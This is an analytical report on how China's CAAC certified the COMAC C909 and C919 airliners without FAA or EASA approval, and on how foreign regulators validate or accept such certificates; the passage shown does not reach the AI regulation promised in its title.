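# China's certification of the COMAC C919 without Western validation, and what it suggests for AI regulation

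## How an airliner is certified and how other states recognise the certificate

The state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) builds the C919, a single-aisle passenger jet with 158 to 192 seats. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certified the design in September 2022, and Chinese airlines have carried passengers on the jet since May 2023. By late November 2026, neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design.

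EASA is reviewing the C919. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* that European pilots were finishing their test flights, though it was unclear when a certificate might follow. According to a Russian news report, *Над китайским самолетом COMAC C919 сгущаются тучи* (2026), COMAC has so far dealt only with the European side and has not said it wants American certification.

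An airliner can be approved in one country but not in another because no world body certifies aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards, and each state's regulator judges designs against its own, more detailed rules.

### From application to type certificate

A type certificate is a regulator's finding that an aircraft design, or "type", meets its airworthiness standards. It does not cover individual aircraft. Getting one for a commercial airliner takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

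The manufacturer applies to the regulator of its own country, the state of design. That regulator certifies the design first and remains responsible for its continuing safety. The aircraft has to meet the rules in force on the date of the application, so that the requirements don't keep changing while the manufacturer designs it. Under American and European rules, this freeze lasts five years for a large aeroplane, and a programme that takes longer may have to meet newer requirements.

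The manufacturer and regulator then settle the certification basis, the full list of requirements for this one design. Most of the requirements come from the rulebook, and the rest are adjustments to it. *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), the working agreement between the FAA and the CAAC, defines each type of adjustment. An exemption releases the manufacturer from a rule. A finding of equivalent safety accepts a design that doesn't literally comply with a rule if something else gives the same protection. A special condition adds a requirement when the design has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover. For example, regulators wrote special conditions for early airliners with electronic flight controls because the existing rules assumed mechanical ones.

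For each requirement, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, which may be a calculation, a laboratory test, a simulation, an inspection, a flight test, or a mix of these. Much of the argument in a certification programme is about whether the proposed method would prove compliance. When the FAA sees a problem, it opens an issue paper, which documents an item that the parties must resolve before the FAA can approve the design. EASA's equivalent in *Airworthiness of type design* (2024) is the certification review item.

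Next, engineers load a test airframe, which never flies, until it breaks, and compare the result with their calculations. Other prototypes go through ground tests of their systems. Test pilots then fly these prototypes to establish the aircraft's flight limits and to test it in very hot and very cold places.

The regulator judges whether this evidence satisfies each requirement, and each such judgement is called a finding of compliance. A large airliner needs more findings than a regulator's engineers can make, so regulators delegate some of them to the manufacturer's own staff. The FAA authorises individual engineers and whole company units to make findings. The EU certifies the manufacturer's design organisation and relies on its internal checks. China combines the manufacturer's design assurance system with direct controls by the CAAC, according to the Council of the European Union's *Agreement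 on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018), the EU's aviation treaty with China. Chinese law also lets designated representatives make findings on the CAAC's behalf.

Once the manufacturer has shown compliance with the whole certification basis, the regulator issues the type certificate. The holder stays responsible for the design for as long as the type flies and needs new approval for any change to it. If a dangerous fault appears in service, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, an order to operators to inspect or repair the aircraft.

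### Certificates for the factory and for the single aircraft

After its design is certified, an airliner needs two more documents before it can carry paying passengers. A production certificate allows a factory to build the type under a quality system that the regulator has approved. A certificate of airworthiness covers a single aircraft, identified by its serial number, and certifies that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

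One state can be responsible for an aircraft's design and another for its production. The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness (IPA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) describes the case of an aircraft with an American type certificate that is built in a Chinese factory. The United States is responsible for the safety of the design, and the CAAC alone issues and oversees the production certificate. Each aircraft exported to the United States still needs its own export certificate.

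### What the Chicago Convention requires

International recognition rests on the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, signed at Chicago on 7 December 1944. Article 33 requires each member state to recognise a certificate of airworthiness that another member has issued for an aircraft on its own register. States must do so only if the requirements behind the certificate are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention (quoted in Sassofia's *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention*).

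Annex 8 to the Convention sets those minimum standards for airworthiness in broad terms and leaves the detail to national rulebooks. It also divides responsibility for keeping aircraft airworthy between two states. According to the FAA's summary, the state of design monitors the safety of the type's global fleet, determines when corrective action must be mandatory, and communicates its decisions to the states of registry. The state of registry issues the certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft on its register and makes sure that the operator keeps the aircraft fit to fly, which includes acting on warnings from the state of design.

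Article 33 therefore applies to the certificate of an individual aircraft, not to the type certificate. The Convention does not require a state to approve a foreign design or to register an aircraft of that design. A state that lets a Chinese-registered jet land is relying on China's certificate for that jet. If it registers one itself, it becomes the state of registry and must have its own grounds for issuing a certificate.

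Under the treaty text in *Chicago Conference* (2013), Article 40 expressly lets an importing state decide freely whether to register an aircraft in one case, when the aircraft's certificate carries a note that it falls short of an international standard. Such an aircraft may also enter another state only with that state's permission.

### Validation and acceptance

A regulator can recognise a foreign type certificate in two ways. It can validate the certificate, which means doing its own review, usually a partial one, before issuing a certificate itself. Or it can accept the foreign certificate as sufficient, with little or no technical review. When two countries both have an aircraft industry, a bilateral agreement commonly sets which certificates are validated, which are accepted, and how extensive a validation may be.

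The EU and China signed their agreement in May 2019, and it took effect on 1 September 2020, as FlightGlobal reported. Under this agreement, a Chinese type certificate always goes through validation. EASA (2021) confirmed this when answering a question about whether it would automatically accept the CAAC's certificate for the C919.

When EASA validates a CAAC certificate, it must build as far as practicable on the tests and inspections the CAAC has already made, and it may not be more demanding than it would be with a similar European product. How much EASA examines for itself depends mainly on the CAAC's record as a certifying authority, EASA's experience of earlier validations with the CAAC, the design and the applicant, and the two regulators' assessments of each other. The agreement requires special scrutiny for the first product in a given category, particularly of the other regulator's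 processes and methods, so a first validation is partly an examination of the CAAC itself.

The agreement is reciprocal in form, but the two sides agreed to rely on each other's design and production approvals to different degrees during a transitional period. The annex sets out what this means for each kind of certificate.

| Certificate | European certificate in China | Chinese certificate in Europe |
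|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Validation, with automatic acceptance of some items such as the flight manual | Validation |
| Significant major change to a design | Validation, in some cases limited to familiarisation | Validation |
| Other major changes and major repairs | Automatic acceptance | Validation |
| Minor changes and repairs | Automatic acceptance | Automatic acceptance |

EASA must issue its type certificate once the CAAC has issued its own, the CAAC has certified that the aircraft complies with the European certification basis, the applicant has met the administrative requirements, and the parties have resolved every issue EASA raised during validation. The last condition gives EASA a lot of discretion, because the agreement sets no deadline for validating an airliner and EASA does not have to issue the certificate while an issue remains open. If China thinks an issue is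 unreasonable, it can take the dispute to a joint board of the two regulators and then to a joint committee of the two parties.

The American arrangement is based on an older agreement, which the two governments made in 2005, but they had no procedures for carrying it out until 2017. AIN's *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation* (2017) reported the signing of those procedures that October. The FAA explains that they let each regulator submit applications to the other for any type of product, so they cover a large Chinese airliner.

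Under the procedures, the second regulator accepts certain approvals, such as those for minor design changes, and validates others at one of two levels. In a streamlined validation, it issues its own approval within 35 working days, without technical review. In a technical validation, it examines the product, and the process has no set length. If the product has never been validated before, the regulator may carry out a full technical validation and choose what to examine. Later projects get a limited one, which must stay within fifteen "safety elements", including novel uses of technology, exemptions and special conditions.

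One of the fifteen is a list of subjects on which the second regulator wants more grounds for confidence in the first. The FAA's list for China is called *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*. To have a subject removed, the CAAC must submit evidence that gaps in its compliance work are consistently infrequent. The FAA may add subjects if it can document persistent gaps. As in the European agreement, a regulator earns the other's reliance on its work project by project.

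Under both agreements, a finding by delegated staff generally has the same validity as one by the regulator itself. When EASA or the FAA relies on the CAAC, it may therefore be relying partly on engineers who work for COMAC, just as the CAAC may be relying partly on engineers at Airbus and Boeing.

The manufacturer has to apply through the CAAC for an FAA review. Under the 2017 procedures, the FAA does not normally validate a foreign design without demonstrated market interest.

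### How closely the three rulebooks match

The FAA certifies large aeroplanes under Part 25 of its regulations, EASA under CS-25, and the CAAC under CCAR-25. New Atlas' *Battery-only 19-seater puts China in the electric airliner race* notes that the CAAC certified the C919 against CCAR-25. China modelled its code on the American one, down to the numbering. The US-China procedures list fourteen parts of the American regulations as airworthiness and environmental standards, and the Chinese list has the same fourteen numbers plus one more. Individual clauses also tend to match, though sometimes with small differences in numbering. For example, a provision on unsafe design features is at 21.21(b)(2) in the American rules and at 21.21(a)(2) in the Chinese ones. CS-25 shares much of the same structure, but it is formally non-binding and takes effect through the certification basis of each project,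 whereas Part 25 is binding regulation.

Standards that share the same numbering can still differ in content, because each regulator amends its text on its own schedule. How closely they agree depends on the versions compared. The FAA and the CAAC therefore keep lists of significant standards differences, those that may require a change to the design or its manuals. FAA's *Obtaining Certification Approval from China* refers manufacturers to these lists. Under the European agreement, a Chinese design must meet EASA's own standards, as they stood when the manufacturer first applied to the CAAC, however similar the Chinese standards are. EASA can also add further technical conditions.

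Differences in wording between the Chinese and American standards are probably the smaller part of the difficulty. Only three of the fifteen safety elements in the US-China procedures concern the text or date of the standards. Most of the others concern the design itself or how the manufacturer proved compliance. When the FAA and the CAAC interpret a rule differently, the interpretation of the authority that issued the rule prevails. COMAC could therefore satisfy the CAAC on every clause of CCAR-25 and still have to satisfy the FAA's interpretation of a nearly identical American clause.

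### The same aircraft under two flags

To fly to a foreign airport, a C919 on the Chinese register needs a type certificate from the CAAC, a production certificate and a Chinese certificate of airworthiness. The destination has to recognise the last of these under Article 33. The airline itself needs traffic rights for the route and, in many places, a safety authorisation as a foreign operator, which EASA issues for flights to the EU. The destination's regulator does not need to have certified the C919. The aircraft made its first scheduled international passenger flight in August 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, in *КМГ*, without a European or American type certificate.

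If a foreign airline buys the aircraft and registers it at home, the home state must issue the certificate of airworthiness, which it can do only for a design it has approved or accepted. In the EU, the design needs a type certificate from EASA. Without one, the sale is also held up in China, because the CAAC's export certificate must state that the aircraft conforms to a design the importing party has approved. The airline also needs its own regulator's approval for maintenance, pilot training and adding the type to its fleet. If it instead leases the C919 with a Chinese crew, the aircraft can stay on the Chinese register and Article 33 applies again.

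Outside the EU and the United States, a government can accept the CAAC's certificate, validate it, or wait for a Western regulator to act. Its airlines may also have a preference. Chen (2026) reported in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* that an executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent group expected the C919 to have more opportunities if Western regulators certified it.

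## The C909 regional jet, which the FAA did not certify and China's neighbours accepted

The C919 is COMAC's second airliner, after the C909, a regional jet with 78 to 90 seats that COMAC called the ARJ21 until November 2024. The CAAC certified the C909 on 30 December 2014, after FAA staff had spent about four years observing the CAAC's certification work. The FAA never certified the jet. By March 2026, airlines had about 210 C909s in service, nearly all in China and a few in Southeast Asia.

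Richard Aboulafia, a harsh critic, still counts the C909 as an achievement. In *Richard Aboulafia Testimony*, Aboulafia (2025) told a commission of the US Congress that Embraer of Brazil was the only other company that had managed to enter the civil jet business since the Second World War. Ten years earlier, he had said that the jet's design was outdated from the start (Bellamy, 2015, *China approves first domestically produced airframe*). That criticism was about whether the jet could compete, not whether it was safe, which is all a regulator has to decide.

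### From launch to type certificate

The Chinese government launched the project in 2002, and the manufacturer applied to the CAAC in 2003. The US International Trade Administration's *Country Studies* gives 2007 as the original date for entry into service, but the first aircraft did not leave the factory until December 2007 and first flew on 28 November 2008.

Luo Ronghuai, who ran the programme at COMAC, expected certification to take at most four years from that flight, but it took six. In a 2015 World Economic Forum interview, *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet*, he blamed the delay on inexperience. Boeing had more than 250 people working on flight-test certification in Seattle, he said, while the certification centre in Shanghai had 50 to 60 and the CAAC another 30 to 40.

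Some of the trouble was in the aircraft. Executives at three suppliers told Reuters (2012) that tests had exposed flaws. In mid-2010 the wings broke in a stress test, below the load the rules require. In tests the next year, the avionics sometimes malfunctioned and engineers found faults in the wiring. The executives spoke anonymously and COMAC declined to comment, but one executive had been in the room when the wings broke. COMAC completed the static tests in April 2011, according to FlightGlobal.

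Weather caused another delay. A manufacturer has to show that its airliner can fly safely in natural ice, and COMAC spent four years looking for enough of it in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest. It finally took a prototype to North America, completed the tests there, and brought the aircraft back in April 2014. An evacuation test also failed when an inflatable slide did not open. A second attempt a week later succeeded, according to Shine, a Shanghai news site.

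The CAAC issued the type certificate under the third revision of CCAR-25, according to AviationPros' *ARJ21-700 Aircraft Obtains the First Type Certificate for Jets in China* (2014). Luo puts the evidence at 3,418 reports and 300,000 pages. COMAC delivered the first aircraft to Chengdu Airlines in November 2015, and it carried its first paying passengers on 28 June 2016. The CAAC did not approve series production until July 2017.

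The CAAC had reasons to be quicker. The Chinese government saw passenger jets as an important indicator of the nation's technological abilities, according to RAND's *China Faces Several Obstacles to Building Successful Domestic Commercial Aircraft Industry* (2014). In *China Sets Sights High for New Regional Jet* (2009), a leaked cable from the U.S. Consulate in Shanghai, a city official said that the central government had set purchase quotas for some state airlines. A procurement official at Shanghai Airlines told the diplomats that the central and city governments had strong-armed reluctant airlines into ordering. When the CAAC urged state airlines to cancel or delay aircraft deliveries during the economic downturn, it exempted the C909 because the jet was Chinese.

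A regulator in this position has a motive to pass weak evidence. Yet the CAAC insisted on the icing tests for years, even though the delay embarrassed the government. This is fairly good evidence that it took the requirements seriously, but weaker evidence of how it behaves without outside scrutiny, because the FAA was watching for most of this period.

### What the FAA's shadow review was for

In a "shadow certification", the FAA observes a foreign regulator certifying an aircraft under that regulator's own rules. The FAA explained in 2018 that it does this to find out whether it can enter into an agreement with the regulator. It takes a more passive role than in a validation and does not necessarily aim to approve the aircraft.

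The FAA needed this exercise because its agreement with China covered small aeroplanes but not large airliners. It had already certified a small Chinese propeller aircraft, the Harbin Y-12. According to Kraus's history of the two regulators' cooperation, *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (2010), the maker applied in September 1992, modified the design to meet American requirements, and received the certificate in March 1995.

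The United States at first helped China with the C909's certification. In 2006 the FAA opened an office in Shanghai to mentor the CAAC through the early stages. According to Kraus, the US Trade and Development Agency approved $1.689 million the same year for four aviation projects in China, including one to help the CAAC oversee and certify the C909. American companies also had a stake in the jet, since they supplied about 70 percent of its parts by value.

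Then the two regulators disagreed about American components. The CAAC wanted more design details than the agreement called for on engines and other parts that the FAA had already certified. The FAA and American manufacturers worried that the CAAC would pass the details on to a new Chinese engine company. In January 2009 the shadow review had still not begun, and the consulate warned that the FAA might miss critical tests. The two sides signed an annex that year on assessing aircraft certification, and the review began in 2010.

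FAA staff followed a sample of the tests. They were present for the flutter tests in Xi'an, which check that airflow cannot set off destructive vibrations in the wings or tail. AIN's *Comac Keeps Faith in ARJ21 Despite Slow Progress* (2013) reported that the FAA and the CAAC jointly reviewed the evacuation tests in September 2012. Luo said FAA staff also followed the natural icing flights, a static test, a maximum-energy brake test, and a test of the lowest speed at which the jet can lift off. He said they examined the whole process for each test they chose, including its basis, method, equipment and result.

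The sample was 53 of more than 300 tests, or at most about one in six, according to *Jet closer to market-entry clearance* (Wang, 2015). That may be enough to judge how a regulator works, but it would not be enough to certify an aircraft. Wang wrote that the FAA was also reviewing how the CAAC understood and applied American airworthiness standards. This mattered because China's first type certification rules were simply translations of the FAA's, according to Shine, and an engineer can translate a rule without knowing what evidence the FAA would accept for it.

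### How the review ended

*China-made regional jet set for delivery, but no U.S. certification* (Govindasamy and Miller, 2015) reports that the review ended in early 2015 without FAA approval. Its sources spoke of tensions over "technical and bureaucratic issues" the year before but did not specify them. People close to COMAC thought the FAA was stalling, partly for political and economic reasons. A CAAC official and people close to the FAA said the two regulators were still working on the outstanding issues.

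The FAA told the two reporters that it had never intended to certify the C909 under the shadow review, and that COMAC planned a derivative of the jet to meet American standards. This fits the FAA's later definition of a shadow certification, but not earlier accounts. In 2009, FAA officials in China told the consulate that the programme would evaluate the CAAC and validate the aircraft at the same time. FlightGlobal reported that the manufacturer's president had hoped to receive the American and Chinese certificates together. The FAA may have narrowed its aims once the programme ran late.

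COMAC officials offer some support for this. They said the C909 took so long that the FAA required design changes to meet newer safety rules, according to a trade-press report on the C919. The US freezes its requirements for only five years, and the C909 took eleven to get its Chinese certificate. If the officials are right, the FAA objected to the aircraft's design because it met old rules, which doesn't imply that the CAAC had applied those rules badly.

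The FAA's conclusion about the CAAC is harder to establish. In 2012 the FAA told Reuters that it would not consider accepting a Chinese certificate for the C919 until it had finished assessing the CAAC on the C909. In October 2017 it signed procedures that let the CAAC submit any type of aircraft for validation. A shadow certification is meant to settle whether such an agreement is possible, so the FAA was presumably satisfied enough to sign. It also kept a list of subjects on which it wanted more confidence in the CAAC. The FAA therefore appears to have approved of the CAAC with reservations, although the link between the shadow review and the 2017 procedures is an inference.

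The FAA therefore did not reject the C909. It examined the CAAC on a sample of tests, and COMAC apparently never got as far as a full American review of the jet. RAND's *Chinese Investment in U.S. Aviation* reports that COMAC had not sought European certification by 2016 because an American certificate would have been broadly accepted in Europe. The South China Morning Post's *Why China's C919 is years away from flying in the US, Europe* noted that the C909 still had neither certificate when the C919 was making its proving flights for Chinese airlines.

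The FAA certified a newer version of the Y-12, a small Chinese propeller aircraft, in early 2016, about a year after the shadow review ended. It was therefore not refusing all Chinese aircraft, although politics may have played a part in the C909's case. A small propeller aircraft is also much easier to certify than a regional jet.

### Sales and leases in Southeast Asia

Some countries recognised Chinese certificates before the C909 had carried any passengers, so they can't have been relying on the jet's service record. In early 2015, Luo said that parts of Southeast Asia and Africa recognised the certificates, and Govindasamy and Miller added some South American countries.

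Foreign airlines were slower to take the aircraft. The table separates the jets they have flown from those they have ordered or announced.

| Country and airline | Aircraft received | Ordered or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, TransNusa | First in 2022, three by March 2025, apparently six by March 2026 | 30 in total |
| Laos, Lao Airlines | Two, in March and September 2025 | None beyond these |
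| Vietnam, Vietjet | Two on lease from April 2025 to April 2026, with a break in late 2025 | Ten more on lease, announced in April 2026 |
| Cambodia, Air Cambodia | None known | Ten, with options for ten more, September 2025 |
| Brunei, GallopAir | None known | Twelve passenger jets and three freighters, September 2023 |

In April 2023, Indonesia's TransNusa became the first airline outside China to fly the C909. Lao Airlines was the second. A state must either validate or accept the Chinese type certificate before registering the jet. We cannot tell from a delivery whether Indonesian or Lao engineers reviewed the design or simply relied on the CAAC's approval.

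Vietnam could begin without making that decision. Vietjet leased its first two jets from Chengdu Airlines and used them on domestic routes. Leasing the crews too meant that the jets could stay on the Chinese register, and Vietnam had only to permit the operation. The ten jets announced in April 2026 come from SPDB Financial Leasing, a Chinese company. Leasing companies normally supply aircraft without crews, so this deal probably requires more of the Vietnamese regulator.

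Cambodia and Brunei will have to recognise the design before their airlines can register the jets they have ordered. An airline can sign an order years before it needs that approval, so an order alone does not show that either country has recognised the design.

Chinese airlines also fly the C909 abroad. Air China began the first such scheduled service, from Hohhot to Ulaanbaatar, in July 2025. Mongolia only had to recognise the Chinese certificate of airworthiness under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention.

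### What the service record can show

In October 2026 COMAC's president, Shen Bo, said that the C909 had safely carried more than 41 million passengers (Xinhua, *China's homegrown C919 jet carries over 8.4 mln passengers*, 2026). The figure comes from the manufacturer through the state news agency. If "safely" means without a fatal accident, this is a good record, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the large passenger count makes it seem.

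At about 70 people per flight, 41 million passengers amount to roughly 600,000 flights. Modern airliners have a fatal accident about once in several million flights. Even a jet five times as dangerous would have a fair chance of flying 600,000 times without one. The record rules out a very dangerous aircraft, but it can't show that the C909 is as safe as an Embraer or an Airbus.

The fleet is also young. COMAC had delivered 22 aircraft by the end of 2019, so about nine in ten have been flying for less than seven years. Cracks and corrosion often take longer than that to appear. Smaller incidents, such as engine shutdowns and faults in the flight controls, would be more informative because they happen more often, but Shen gave no count of them. Nearly all the flying has been in China, where reports of such incidents go first to the CAAC.

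### Technical judgement or reliance on the CAAC

The timing is some evidence that the neighbours judged the C909 for themselves. No foreign airline received one until eight years after China certified it, when the jet had been in service for six years. A cautious regulator might well have waited to see how it performed. But COMAC was building few aircraft in those years and Chinese airlines took nearly all of them, so foreign airlines may simply have had to wait for supply.

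Other evidence also suggests that China's neighbours relied on the CAAC's certification. Some states recognised CAAC certificates before the C909 had any track record, and Vietjet's first lease let Vietnam leave responsibility for airworthiness largely with China. Staffing is another reason to expect reliance. The CAAC and the Shanghai centre together had 80 to 100 people for the C909 and still struggled, and a country that builds no airliners is unlikely to keep a comparable team.

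In Vietnam, both of Vietjet's lessors are Chinese, and the ten additional jets are for flights to China. These commercial ties could explain why the airline wanted the aircraft, but not necessarily why the regulator accepted it. None of these deals is evidence that a government pressed its regulator to approve the jet. The diplomatic explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the simpler explanation that small regulators depend on larger ones.

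This dependence is normal. A small state that buys an Airbus usually relies similarly on EASA's work, and nobody takes this as a sign of political pressure. But if Indonesia and Laos both relied on the CAAC, their acceptances add little evidence to the CAAC's own finding that the C909 is safe. A validation report from either country, listing the issues its engineers raised and how COMAC resolved them, would be much stronger evidence than further deliveries.

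## China's certification of the C919

COMAC applied to the CAAC for a type certificate for the C919 on 28 October 2010, and the CAAC issued it on 29 September 2022. The process took almost twelve years, about as long as it had for the C909. The time from first flight to certificate was shorter, at five years and five months compared with six years for the C909.

The C919 was also harder to certify. Zhao (2024), in *Airworthiness engineering and practices of COMAC C919 airplane*, describes its fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces and keep the aircraft within limits of speed, pitch and bank. The tailplane, fin and tail cone are made of composites, which COMAC had never used for a main structure. Zhao is a former president of COMAC, so this is the manufacturer's account, but it is the fullest one in English. The engines were less work for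 the CAAC because the FAA and EASA had already certified them in December 2016.

COMAC launched the programme in 2008 and planned to fly the first prototype in 2014. It completed the preliminary design review in 2011, rolled out the prototype in November 2015 and flew it on 5 May 2017. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022), the jet received its type inspection authorisation in November 2020. This is the regulator's approval to begin the flight tests that count towards the certificate. The six prototypes had finished their test flights by 19 July 2022. China Eastern Airlines took delivery of the first production aircraft that December and carried its first paying passengers on 28 May 2023.

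### How much the prototypes flew

China Daily's *Thousands of test hours on C919 jet needed before OK* (2017) reported that COMAC planned 729 test projects and 4,200 hours of flying before certification. Airbus and Boeing typically need about 3,000 hours for a single-aisle jet, and the larger Airbus A350 needed 2,600. COMAC's earlier C909 needed about 5,000.

COMAC flew the C919 more than it had planned, by its own count. *The airport characteristics of C919* (2024), COMAC slides that China presented at an ICAO meeting, lists more than 6,000 flight hours, 2,000 flights and 500 flight tests, along with 1,600 ground tests. The hours don't appear to include airline service, for which COMAC gives a separate figure. But the slides give no dates, so some of the flying may have come after the CAAC certified the plane.

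A high total of test flying does not by itself indicate a safer aircraft, because an inexperienced manufacturer tends to find problems late, modify the prototypes and repeat the tests. AirInsight reported that engineers found structural problems with the C919's engine mountings and tailplane soon after the first flight, and that the modifications slowed the test campaign.

In January 2022, Yang Zhenmei, an airworthiness official at the CAAC, told a Chinese news outlet that test pilots had completed 34 of 276 planned flights and 1,694 of 3,273 test points, each a manoeuvre or measurement under set conditions. *COMAC C919 still needs some 240 flights until certification* (AirInsight, 2022) reports these figures, which are hard to reconcile because about half the test points were complete after only an eighth of the flights. AirInsight assumed that Yang was counting only certification flights,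 in which case the test points may include earlier flying by the company.

The test flights were finished six months later. During that time, Covid restrictions had stranded four of the six prototypes in Xi'an, and testing did not fully resume until May. If Yang's plan stayed in place, the pilots made about 240 certification flights in half a year, after making only 34 in the previous fourteen months. The prototypes could physically fly that often, since one made eight flights in under two weeks that January. The CAAC may also have combined or dropped some tests. AirInsight's *C919 is certified* noted that COMAC had moved the test flights away from Shanghai to places where flight-tracking services were less common, so outsiders had little chance of checking.

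### What the public can see

On 9 August 2022, three weeks after the last test flight, the CAAC proposed special conditions and exemptions for the C919. It gave industry and the public 15 working days to comment, as Zhu reported in *CAAC seeks opinions on C919 exemptions* (2022). American and European regulators regularly issue special conditions for new Boeing and Airbus jets, according to RTHK's *Chinese commercial jet nears operation* (2022).

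The timing made the consultation less useful. Zhao writes that the CAAC prescribed several special conditions for the flight-control protections and that COMAC flight-tested the aircraft to show compliance. COMAC must therefore have known what the conditions required well before August, and by August it had the test results. Tightening a condition would have meant reopening a finished test programme a month before the CAAC issued the certificate.

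The exemptions may be more important, but neither Zhu nor Zhao lists them. Zhao only outlines the certification basis, which consists of five parts of the Chinese regulations plus the special conditions, findings of equivalent safety and exemptions.

Zhao is more informative about procedure. COMAC wrote 66 certification plans, one for the whole aircraft and 65 for its systems, to reach agreement with the CAAC on how it would show compliance. Towards the end of the process, COMAC went through the certification basis section by section and recorded the evidence for each in a checklist. Many of the methods came from American documents, including an FAA circular on composite structures and the US industry's guidelines for safety assessment. As described, the procedure is close to what Airbus or Boeing would do, but the description doesn't show how demanding the CAAC was when it judged the results.

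Even the revision of the main standard, CCAR-25, is uncertain. Aviation for Aviators' blog post *The Chinese COMAC C919 Receives Type Certification* (2022) names the third revision, which the CAAC had also used for the C909. Zhao, who was in a far better position to know, cites the fourth revision when explaining COMAC's safety analysis but does not say outright which revision the CAAC applied.

An aircraft's type certificate data sheet summarises its certification basis and operating limits. The FAA and EASA post theirs online, but the C919's is hard to find, if the CAAC has published it at all. The full texts of the special conditions and exemptions are also hard to find. The CAAC keeps the test reports and the compliance checklist private too, but it would be less fair to fault it for this. Western regulators don't normally publish these documents for Boeing or Airbus either, because they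 contain commercial secrets.

### The flight-deck rule

Section 25.1302, a human-factors rule in the American and European standards, sets requirements for designing a flight deck around the crew and for managing crew errors. AIN's *Comac C919 Stumbles on FAA Flight Deck Standards* (October 2018) reported that engineers were re-evaluating the C919's flight deck to meet these requirements. AIN's source said that the FAA, but not the CAAC, required compliance with the section.

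The claim that the CAAC left 25.1302 out of its requirements for the C919 comes from one anonymous person who worked closely with COMAC. If it is true, the most likely reason is the age of the application rather than a lower standard for China's own jet. The FAA added 25.1302 to its rules in May 2013, two and a half years after COMAC had applied to the CAAC. Under the freeze on requirements, an American airliner with the same application date would not have had to meet the new rule at first either.

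The FAA would probably apply 25.1302 to the C919 despite the age of COMAC's application, because the C919 took much longer than the five years that the American freeze lasts. The plane's software raises a similar question because, according to Zhao, COMAC followed DO-178B, an industry standard that a newer edition replaced in 2011.

Whether a design complies with 25.1302 is also partly a matter of judgement. EASA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018), a paper for a group of Western certification authorities, notes that those authorities interpreted the section differently even though they had harmonised both the rule and the guidance. COMAC could have redesigned the flight deck to satisfy one authority and still have had to persuade another that it complied.

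It is unclear how far the redesign had got when the CAAC certified the jet. Eight months after the first report, AIN's *Flight Deck Woes Still Hampering C919* (2019) described trouble with the flight deck, this time with integrating the avionics. One person said this was because "no one is talking to each other".

### Who COMAC and the CAAC answer to

The Chinese state owns COMAC. The central government is the largest shareholder, and the city of Shanghai and several state companies hold most of the rest. The CAAC is part of the Ministry of Transport, according to Airgways' *Certificación COMAC C919* (2022). COMAC and the CAAC therefore both ultimately answer to the State Council, China's cabinet.

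The French, German and Spanish governments also own part of Airbus, about a quarter in total, but none of them can give orders to its regulator, EASA, which is an EU agency. In China, the manufacturer and the regulator both answer to the cabinet, which answers to the Communist Party.

China's leadership openly supported the C919's development and approval. In 2017 an official of the industry ministry joined COMAC in promising more resources to speed up the approval. When the test flights ended in 2022, COMAC credited the Party's leadership under Xi Jinping. *China's C919 jet obtains milestone certificate for commercial flight* (2022) reports that Vice Premier Liu He spoke at the ceremony where COMAC received the certificate. Smart Aviation APAC's *China’s President Uses C919’s Successful Certification To Trumpet China’s Technological Prowess* (2022) describes how Xi then promoted the achievement.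 At the ceremony for the first commercial flight, the minister of industry called the development of large aircraft a strategic decision of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization.

A CAAC engineer who wanted to withhold a finding of compliance would have known all this. None of it is evidence that anyone told the CAAC to mark a test as passed, but engineers could feel pressure without an order.

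The strongest evidence that the CAAC would not sign whatever COMAC gave it is that the programme kept missing its dates. COMAC first aimed for certification in 2020, then 2021. In April 2021 China Eastern still hoped to receive its first aircraft by the end of that year. A more lenient regulator could have issued the certificate sooner.

The delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of it had other causes. COMAC made the first flight three years late, before the CAAC's flight tests could have delayed anything. The structural modifications and the pandemic then caused further delays. Yang confirmed in January 2022 that the programme was behind schedule, partly because of Covid, and did not mention any dispute over evidence. We would learn more from a case in which COMAC said it was ready and the CAAC disagreed, like the search for natural ice that delayed the C909 for four years.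 No comparable case has come to light for the C919.

On 13 September 2022 Chinese media reported that the CAAC would issue the certificate on 19 September, according to AirInsight's *COMAC C919 set for a 9/19 certification*. Written as 9/19, that date matches the digits in the aircraft's name. The CAAC issued the certificate ten days later, on 29 September, just before the National Day holiday and less than three weeks before a Party congress. This timing would have suited the leadership, but September was also the natural time to finish, because the test flights had ended in July and the comment period at the end of August.

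The two organisations work closely together in other ways. COMAC employs its own airworthiness engineers to check compliance, and Zhao writes that it is allowed to approve minor design changes and general repairs itself. Chen reports in *China's widebody C929 could arrive early on revved-up development plan* that CAAC specialists have been assessing designs and offering feedback while COMAC develops the C929, a long-range jet. Western regulators also talk to manufacturers early, since changing a drawing costs less than changing a prototype. But specialists who have helped to shape a design may later be reluctant to find fault with it, especially when their government wants the aircraft to succeed.

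### Hong Kong, Macao and the C929

The FAA had observed the CAAC's work on the C909. The aviation authorities of Hong Kong and Macao, which are Chinese territories, were among the regulators that took part in the CAAC's work on the C919.

Hong Kong's Civil Aviation Department played a substantial part in the C919's certification. It joined the work in 2012 at the CAAC's invitation, having joined the C909's certification in 2007, according to its *Welcome Commercial Aircraft Corporation ARJ21 and C919 Aircraft to Hong Kong*. From 2019 it helped evaluate crew qualifications, scheduled maintenance, the cabin evacuation demonstration and the list of equipment that may be out of order when the aircraft departs. The Hong Kong Government's *DGCA attends C919 T5 Test Completion cum Aircraft Evaluation Report Presentation Ceremony* reports more than 80 meetings. The department also sent a pilot to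 Shanghai for two months to help test the training for C919 crews. Macao's role is less well documented, though its regulator was one of the three that jointly carried out the evaluation.

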